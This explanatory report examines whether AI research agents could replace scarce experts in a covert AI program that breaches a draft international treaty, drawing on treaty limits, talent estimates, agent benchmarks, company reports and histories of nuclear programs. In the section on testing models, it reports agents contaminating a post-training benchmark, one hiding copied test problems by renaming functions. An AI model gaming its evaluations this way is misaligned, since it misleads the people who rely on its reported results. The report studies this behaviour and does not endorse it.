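# AI research agents as substitutes for scarce experts in covert AI programs

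## Why a secret AI program needs scarce experts

Several research groups have proposed an international agreement to limit AI development, though none is in force. It would require states to stop training AI models above a certain size and to let other states check that they had stopped. Any such proposal has to account for cheating, since a state could sign the agreement, hide some of its AI chips and continue development in secret. A covert program is secret development that breaches an agreement the state has joined. It would need both hidden chips and people who know how to use them to produce a capable model, and few people have that knowledge.

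Secret programs may not always need these experts. AI companies are trying to automate their own engineering and research with research agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, read the results and continue over many steps toward a research or engineering goal. If such agents can do the experts' work, a cheater's shortage of experts matters less, and so does much of what other governments hoped to learn by monitoring the experts.

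### What an agreement would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that restricts both the use of chips and research into better AI methods. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building superintelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, so their limits are strict. They call the numbers in those limits best guesses.

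The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. Under the draft, no state may carry out or permit a run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The draft sets its ceiling a little below that to leave a margin for better algorithms.

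Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. This means further training of an already trained model, by examples or reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful attempts), to give it skills or behavior. Scher and colleagues had older models in mind for this limit. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run and alter them. No treaty can recall these files, but Scher and colleagues think states could still prevent large alterations, since those take a lot of computing.

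The hardware rule requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip. Sixteen such chips, running well, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The authors chose the limit partly because a small undeclared cluster would take so long to reach the prohibited size. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and the authors are unsure whether anyone would find a cluster of that size.

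The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread a training run over many unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and chip fabrication. Medical, industrial and other specialized AI stays legal. The draft covers research because better methods can substitute for chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take less than 4×10^22, and the cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink proportionally.

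### Why inspectors follow the chips, and what chips leave out

Chips are the obvious thing to track because they are physical, expensive and come from very few places. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for them. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its earlier verification work recommends tracking chips ahead of data centers for this reason, and adds that training compute is a useful though imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Inspectors need a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

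A covert program needs more than chips and data centers, which are the easiest inputs to count. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of AI progress, and notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A covert program could take some algorithms and data from the open literature, perhaps several months behind the frontier, and could steal more. It would still need people who can make the stolen method work on its own machines. AI companies also act as if they need skilled people as well as hardware. David Luan, then head of Amazon's lab for artificial general intelligence, said in a 2025 podcast interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that companies pay so much for both because they are trying to assemble "critical mass on both talent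 and compute".

### The jobs in a training effort

Cluster operators keep thousands of chips, with their cabling, power and cooling, running as one machine for weeks, and they find and replace failing parts before a training run loses days. Other engineers write the distributed training code, which splits one model and its computation across the chips. Bad code leaves the chips waiting for one another much of the time, or causes errors in the run that show up only later.

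Data preparation means collecting text, code and images, removing junk and duplicates, and deciding how much of each kind to train the model on. Increasingly, it also means using other models to generate training data.

Post-training turns the resulting model, which mostly predicts the next word, into one that carries out tasks. Luan said his lab's staff built simulated copies of workplace software, such as an accounting package or a medical records system. The model set itself a goal inside one of them, tried to reach it, and got a reward if it succeeded. Each of these environments needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, or the model learns the wrong behavior. Evaluators face a similar difficulty when they test a model during and after training to find out whether a change helped or only seemed to.

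Choosing what to try is the hardest of these jobs to write down. A research team has far more ideas than chips to test them on. Small experiments help somewhat. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But as Scher reports, practitioners find that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and some of the most consequential innovations change in value with the scale of training. A lead researcher therefore has to commit to a large training run on incomplete evidence. A company with several large clusters can recover from a few failed runs, but a covert program with one modest cluster probably can't.

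### How many people can do this

In their notes to Article IX, which covers checking compliance with the research restrictions, Scher and colleagues collect estimates that range from about a hundred people to tens of millions.

| Who is in the count | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a very large compute budget | under 150 |
| People critical to frontier AI development | hundreds |
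| Technical staff of the top AI companies | about 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | about 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | about 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | several million to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. The authors added up the contributors named in six announcements and technical reports, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 down to 168 for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and got 2,708. Anthropic and xAI do not publish comparable lists, so the authors nearly doubled the sum to allow for them and for other companies. Luan's number is his own judgment of how many people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". The treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also cites it. The authors say people commonly believe that the critical group numbers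 in the hundreds, and the only support they give for this is Luan's remark.

Most of the spread comes from counting different things. An author list includes everyone who worked on some part of a model, even people who could not have built the rest of it. Conference attendance includes students and academics who have never used a large cluster. Luan was counting people who can lead. Estimates also differ when people ask roughly the same question. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that hundreds to thousands of experts are able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. A year later, Scher gave a larger number for a narrower set of fields, calling tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to frontier AI alone.

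The right figure also depends on who is using it. An inspectorate that wants to be sure it misses nobody should use a high figure and watch tens of thousands of people, but a covert program needs only one working team. The reports on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, all Chinese models, name between 168 and 199 people each. That range is probably a better guide to the team a covert program would have to assemble than any count of the world's researchers, though it is rough, since such lists may leave out the people who built the data center or earlier versions of the code.

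### Slower work and a greater risk of exposure

The talent limit is how much a shortage of skilled people limits what a covert program can achieve with its chips. The term covers two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that having too few experts slows the work, because runs fail for reasons nobody understands, chips sit idle, and testing poor ideas uses a lot of compute. The second is that recruiting experts makes the program easier to detect, because foreign governments can identify them and notice when they change jobs.

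A shortage of experts would plausibly slow a covert program, given the jobs they do, but nobody has been able to measure the effect. A legal ban would make the shortage worse. Scher expects that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he labels speculative. If effort were proportional to headcount, 50 to 500 people out of 5,000 would remain. That would be enough for one or two teams if they were all in one place, but they would be scattered. The estimate fits private companies and individuals better than a government that violates the ban, because a government can promise its own researchers immunity from prosecution.

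The argument that recruiting experts would expose a secret program depends on what an agreement would allow inspectors to do. Article IX provides for interviewing former restricted researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing resident auditors in organizations that could easily resume restricted research. The version on the If Anyone Builds It site adds monitoring of the researchers' whereabouts. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring, and running sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. Each new recruit might also reveal the program. There is some precedent for treating scientists themselves as a proliferation risk. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

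How much gathering experts would reveal about a covert program depends on the state. The United States and China already have the experts at home, so either could quietly transfer them to a covert program, and outsiders would see a hundred or so known researchers disappear from public view. A country without a frontier AI company would have to recruit abroad, in a small field where people know each other. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but say that monitoring might miss work on some alternative approach to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

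A cheater can hire more people and go faster at a greater risk of discovery, or stay small and progress slowly. AI research agents might let it go faster without hiring more people. When the MIRI team wrote its treaty text, this was a future concern. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much by their own work. By June 2026, Scher thought AI systems would likely be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement came into force.

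Near the end of his paper, Scher writes that most AI research will take both human experts and compute until AI models become good enough at it, and only compute afterwards. The same hidden data center would then run both the experiments and the agents that devise them. Scher does not say when that point will come, or whether it will come all at once. Agents might well take over work on the training code long before anyone would trust them to choose which experiments to run, and a cheater would then still need a few of the experts who are hardest to find.

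## Which parts of machine-learning engineering agents can now do

Research agents can already do much of the coding and post-training in a training effort, at least on small models. There is much less evidence that they can do work involving thousands of chips. Their post-training can be measured on a public benchmark and compared with a human-made product, but the evidence that they can keep a large cluster running comes mostly from what companies say about themselves.

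### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known general measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

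P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so a model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though the model may need far less time. An even chance is not very reliable. If β were 1, the same model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

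METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how far the company has automated its own work, gives later METR results of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

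METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few that are long enough. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results. The value for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a minimum.

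An agent with a long time horizon can keep a project on course for many steps, which earlier models could not do. But the horizon is an average over many kinds of task, so it can't show which jobs in a training effort the agent could take over.

### What AI companies report about their own work

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts only the lines Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's equivalent as 50 percent of new code, though the two companies may count differently.

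The share of code lines credited to Claude is a poor measure of how much of the thinking it did. An engineer can set the goal, pick the design and reject three drafts, and Claude still gets credit for every line of the fourth. Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

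Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index is meant to measure whether people or AI lead the work. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. In August 2026, 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

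Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders cannot yet verify the number, but Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

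Both companies have a commercial interest in impressive figures. A bigger problem with applying the figures to a covert program is that they describe agents surrounded by experts who choose the tasks, write the prompts and notice mistakes. Figures on how much work agents save experts don't show how well the same agents would do for people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

### Post-training

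*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours, one H100 and internet access to improve a small base model (one that has only learned to predict text). Its 28 tasks pair each of four base models, of up to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven target benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks cover mathematics, and the others cover graduate-level science, coding, function calling (writing correct commands to other software), creative writing and health advice.

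The agent starts without code, training data or settings. It has to find data, write and run the training program, check the result and submit a trained model. It is not allowed to train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model. Another AI model checks for both violations, and a run that breaks either rule gets the untrained model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete short Python functions. It assembled 203,178 training examples, with a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and started a training run that would have taken almost 15 hours. The run timed out with less than four hours left for the task. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and fixed an unrelated error that stopped the model from loading. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more on 30,000 examples. Gemma's test score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent.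 A practiced engineer would probably have estimated the training time first, but the agent recovered from its mistake without help.

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven benchmarks. Each weight is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score is that of the version the model's developer post-trained and released. Benchmarks on which the developers gained little therefore count for more. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science together make up about 45 percent of the total, and function calling only about 7 percent.

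In March 2026 the best agent on PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 percent, against 51.1 percent for the official models. *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports later scores of 34.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 41.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The startup Intology got 44.7 percent by running Opus 5 inside Locus, its own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its steps). Intology says that the benchmark's creators verified the result and checked it for cheating. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from several Chinese research institutions and Alibaba, reports 39.0 percent with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

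| Agent or baseline | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models shown examples in the prompt | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 in a standard harness | 31.7 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1 | Clark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
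| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8 | Clark |
| Claude Opus 5 in Locus | 44.7 | Clark |
| Official models | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

The lower part of this scale is easy to reach. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples in the prompt raises their score from 7.5 to 18.1 percent without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30 percent fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, new methods or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The best agents are now well into that harder range.

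TrainExplorer's models still trail the official ones mainly in competition mathematics, where they scored 11 percent against 29, and in creative writing, where they scored 35 against 70. Under the benchmark's weights, these two subjects account for about three-fifths of the remaining gap. TrainExplorer's models beat the official ones at function calling, 92 to 85 percent, and came fairly close in graduate-level science.

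Comparing the agents' models with the official ones does not show that the best agent is now almost as good as a professional post-training team. The comparison is unfair to the agents because the expert teams used thousands of chip-hours. I think it is more unfair to the teams, because an official model has to handle every kind of task, while each of the agents' models is trained for one test.

More computing power also helps. On Intology's variant of the benchmark, which lifts the limit of ten hours on one chip, Locus scored 51.6 percent with more than 4,000 H100-hours. Its models together beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 4,000 H100-hours is about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, well under the draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23.

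The harness matters almost as much as the model. The Locus harness added more than ten points to Opus 5's score, and TrainExplorer added seven to GLM-5.2's. A covert program that could build or copy a good harness could therefore improve its agents without a better model.

### Finding and making training data

PostTrainBench also provides evidence on data preparation, because agents have to find or make their own data and put much of their effort into it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two systems built for this work. DataMaster keeps a branching record of its data-engineering attempts and a shared pool of the resources it finds. ANDES generates new training data and uses diagnostic reports to steer what it generates next.

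ANDES seems to make a large difference. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 scored 33.4 percent with it, according to *TrainExplorer*. Rank and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 in an ordinary harness, where it scored 7.5 percent, no better than leaving the base models alone. They ran it only once, and other parts of the setup may have differed, but chance is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

These datasets are small. Opus 4.5's first attempt used about 200,000 examples, which was too many for its ten hours. Training a frontier model from scratch takes trillions of words, and none of these systems has to collect or clean data on that scale. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in PostTrainBench, where an agent that picks bad data finds out within hours and can try again.

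### Writing fast training code

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

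The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup for real training. Leading companies have tuned their code for years, so a gain that large is no longer possible there. A covert program short of experts might gain more, since inexperienced engineers write slow code and an agent could remove much of the waste. Anthropic also doesn't say how far a person would get in a week or a month, so the result shows that agents can beat a day of skilled work, but not that they can beat the best people can do.

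An older test, the NanoGPT Speedrunning Benchmark of 2025, did compare agents with the best human results. It is based on a public contest to train a GPT-2-type model as fast as possible. Rank and colleagues note that the best agents recovered only 46 percent of the human speedup, even with hints. Models have improved so much since then that the figure is out of date.

Some of the gain in any such task can come from chip-level code, the low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic on a particular chip. Anthropic does not break down its 52-fold figure, so it is unclear how much of Mythos Preview's gain came from such code and how much from removing ordinary inefficiency. The other results that Rank and colleagues cite date from 2025. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, models achieved moderate speedups without inventing new algorithms. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system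 that generates and selects many variants of a program, discovered new algorithms. Neither result shows whether an agent could make a large model train efficiently on an unfamiliar type of chip.

Distributed training code is a more serious gap. A covert program would need it for any large model, and these tests provide almost no evidence that an agent could write it. PostTrainBench uses a single chip and lists the lack of distributed training among its limitations, while Anthropic's task trains a small model.

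### Working with other people's code

A training effort also depends on large existing codebases, which engineers must understand before they can safely change them. The data company Snorkel AI tests this ability in AI agents with Senior SWE-Bench, which includes open-ended requests to design and build new features. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, distinguishes a basic solve rate from a "tasteful" one, which also reflects an AI judge's view of the code and the design preferences for each task. In early July, GPT-5.5 had a basic rate of 56.8 percent but a tasteful rate of 15.9 percent. Fable 5 had the highest tasteful rate, at 29.1 percent.

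Three weeks later, Ehrenberg (2026) published new results based on three trials per model and a panel of AI judges. Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with a tasteful rate of 34.7 percent. GPT-5.5 rose from 15.9 to 29.5 percent although it was not a new model, so the rate evidently depends considerably on how Snorkel runs and judges the test. A gap between working code and good code is still plausible, and it would matter in a long project because each month's work builds on the last.

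Anthropic is more positive about the quality of Claude's code. It says many of its staff considered the code worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also tested an automated reviewer on its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Such a reviewer is useful to a team with few people who can review code, but the team would still need another way to find the remaining bugs.

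Published research is another source of code for a covert program. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, agents get the code and data behind a paper and must rerun the code to confirm the results. Agents succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and Anthropic says they were scoring close to the maximum fifteen months later. However, AI companies often describe a method without releasing its code, and rebuilding a method from a description is harder than rerunning working code.

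### Keeping the cluster running

Supervising a large training run is tricky and involves rules of thumb and mid-run interventions. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that AI systems could help monitor and repair training runs, but that data on how well they do this "remains limited".

In the most relevant case, at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected two to three days of work. Anthropic chose this example as an illustration, so it shows that an agent can solve such a problem but not how often.

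Anthropic gives a success rate for the wider group of open-ended tasks that includes this one. The rate was 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the group includes many tasks that don't involve clusters.

The closest public test of cluster operation may be ITBench-AA, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each of its 59 scenarios gives the agent a saved snapshot of a fault in Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many machines, and the agent has to name the root cause. Diagnosis is a large part of a cluster operator's job, but the fault in a snapshot doesn't get worse while the agent works, and the agent never has to decide whether to stop an expensive run. A software agent also can't replace a failed chip or cable, so a covert program would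 still need technicians on site.

### Testing models and choosing experiments

In almost all of these studies, people did one of the harder jobs, deciding how to tell success from failure, before the agent began. PostTrainBench comes with its evaluation program, and Anthropic's speedup task comes with correctness checks. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether agents can design a good test for a new model or build the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs.

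Agents sometimes exploit the tests they are given. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of contamination or use of forbidden models among a later batch of agents. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, was responsible for 12 of them in 84 runs, and in one case it renamed functions, which hid the copied test problems. An inexperienced team might well accept such a score as genuine.

Agents also tend to settle on a method early. Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. When results were poor, agents usually adjusted the data or settings and kept the same method.

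*TrainExplorer* tries to correct this with a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent uses the library to list methods that might suit the task, and other agents then change one component at a time to see which change helped. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8 percent, compared with 32.5 percent without the planning stage and 34.2 percent without the rule about single changes. This is encouraging for a program with few experts, because published papers and a simple experimental rule supplied part of what an experienced researcher would otherwise contribute.

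Anthropic let agents run a whole research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, a difficulty human researchers also have with ideas from small experiments.

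Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, over the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

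The researcher was known to have chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. An agent's advice would therefore help a weak researcher more than a strong one, who would often do worse by following it. A covert program short of experts would have more weak researchers, but also fewer people able to tell when the agent was wrong.

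## What a team without experts would still lack

In nearly all of this evidence, experts directed the agents or designed their tests, so it is unclear how well the agents would work for non-experts. The staff of a covert program short of experts might be competent programmers and physicists who have never trained a large model.

How well agents would serve such a team depends partly on how much of the experts' skill is written down. Agents can learn from code, papers and manuals, but they have much less information about skills that experts never recorded.

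### Knowledge that documents leave out

Sociologists of science call this unwritten part tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents. MacKenzie sets out the evidence in *Knowing Machines*. It comes from histories of the weapons programs and interviews with American designers.

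When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb, and some of them thought the rest would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had guessed that three experienced physicists and about as many junior ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

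By the 1980s nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgment to decide which parts to trust. One tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A new designer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working beside senior people. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers.

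Documents were not enough for other countries to copy the American atomic bomb quickly. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, named 70 people he wanted and ended up needing many times that number. Britain took five years, even though its team included people who had worked at Los Alamos.

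These delays are weaker evidence than they look. Both countries also had to make their own plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The American designers had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgment, since most people at the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests (though the minority who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered). The first tests of the foreign programs also all seem to have worked. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded, though only on paper (Nautilus, *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). A lack of tacit knowledge seems to have made nuclear programs slower and larger without stopping them.

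Iraq's nuclear weapons program is probably the closest parallel to a covert AI program with good tools and few experts. It had ample computers, some weapons-related software, a thorough collection of the published literature and much of the specialized equipment. It began in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb in 1991, when international inspectors dismantled it. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite a verdict that its "nuclear Achilles heel" was a lack of skilled personnel. But the program also faced a harder route to bomb material after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

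Having the right people may not be enough either. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that past biological weapons programs could gather the necessary information and expertise and still fail. Success also depended on how they organized and managed the work, which affected whether their members learned from one another. One case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its earlier attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that it faced the same organizational constraints as much larger programs. She adds that secrecy makes these constraints worse, because a covert program has to restrict how knowledge spreads.

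### How machine learning differs from weapons work

Machine learning is much easier to learn from records than bomb-making. Almost all the work happens on computers, so engineers leave behind code, settings and logs. They can record almost anything that happens inside a model during training, whereas bomb designers could not put instruments inside the device, where they most wanted them, without stopping it from working. Many machine learning experiments also finish within hours and produce a numerical score. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects research on AI capabilities to be comparatively easy to automate because agents can improve a score that a program checks. An agent that lacks a piece of tacit knowledge can often rediscover it by trial and error.

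AI companies may also be writing down more of what their staff know. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that businesses that adopt agents are turning their engineers' experience into digital files. His example of such experience was keeping a chip-making machine running when things go wrong, which takes decades to learn. The skill of rescuing a training run could be recorded too, because a company that wants an agent to do the job needs someone to write the instructions, and written instructions can be taken out of the company.

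Large training runs are the part of machine learning that most resembles weapons work. They are expensive, so few people have led one, and much of what those people know is rules of thumb. Meta took the unusual step of publishing its logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it trained around the end of 2021 on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. At other points the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, shot up instead of falling. When that happened, the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved before the spike, lowered the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the model) and resumed training.

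Today's agents could probably handle many of these restarts, since the symptoms are visible and the remedies are standard. Deciding whether a troubled run is worth saving is harder. A jump in the loss might pass by itself, or it might mean the settings are wrong and every further day on the cluster is wasted. A logbook of the engineers' choices doesn't show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

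How much this matters depends on the size of the runs. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run at the draft treaty's ceiling in about twelve days, so an inexperienced team could make many runs and learn from its failures. A run ten times larger would take four months, so the same team could learn from only about three a year.

### A trial with novices

A direct test would give the same coding agents to novices and to experts, and compare the models they trained. The closest experiment on novices was done in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a way of producing a virus. Half were randomly assigned to have access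 to the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. Everyone received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI helped or hurt.

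So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

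Participants with AI got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The AI's advice was least useful when it was wrong and its users couldn't tell. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but were about as likely to ask for the right materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge an answer and ask a better follow-up question, while novices may not know enough to notice a mistake. Participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

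That task was growing human cells in culture. People normally learn cell culture from a mentor, so the researchers had expected beginners to struggle. Yet 55 percent of the participants without AI succeeded, as did 69 percent of those with it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners can evidently learn some tacit skills without a teacher if they have eight weeks and instructional videos.

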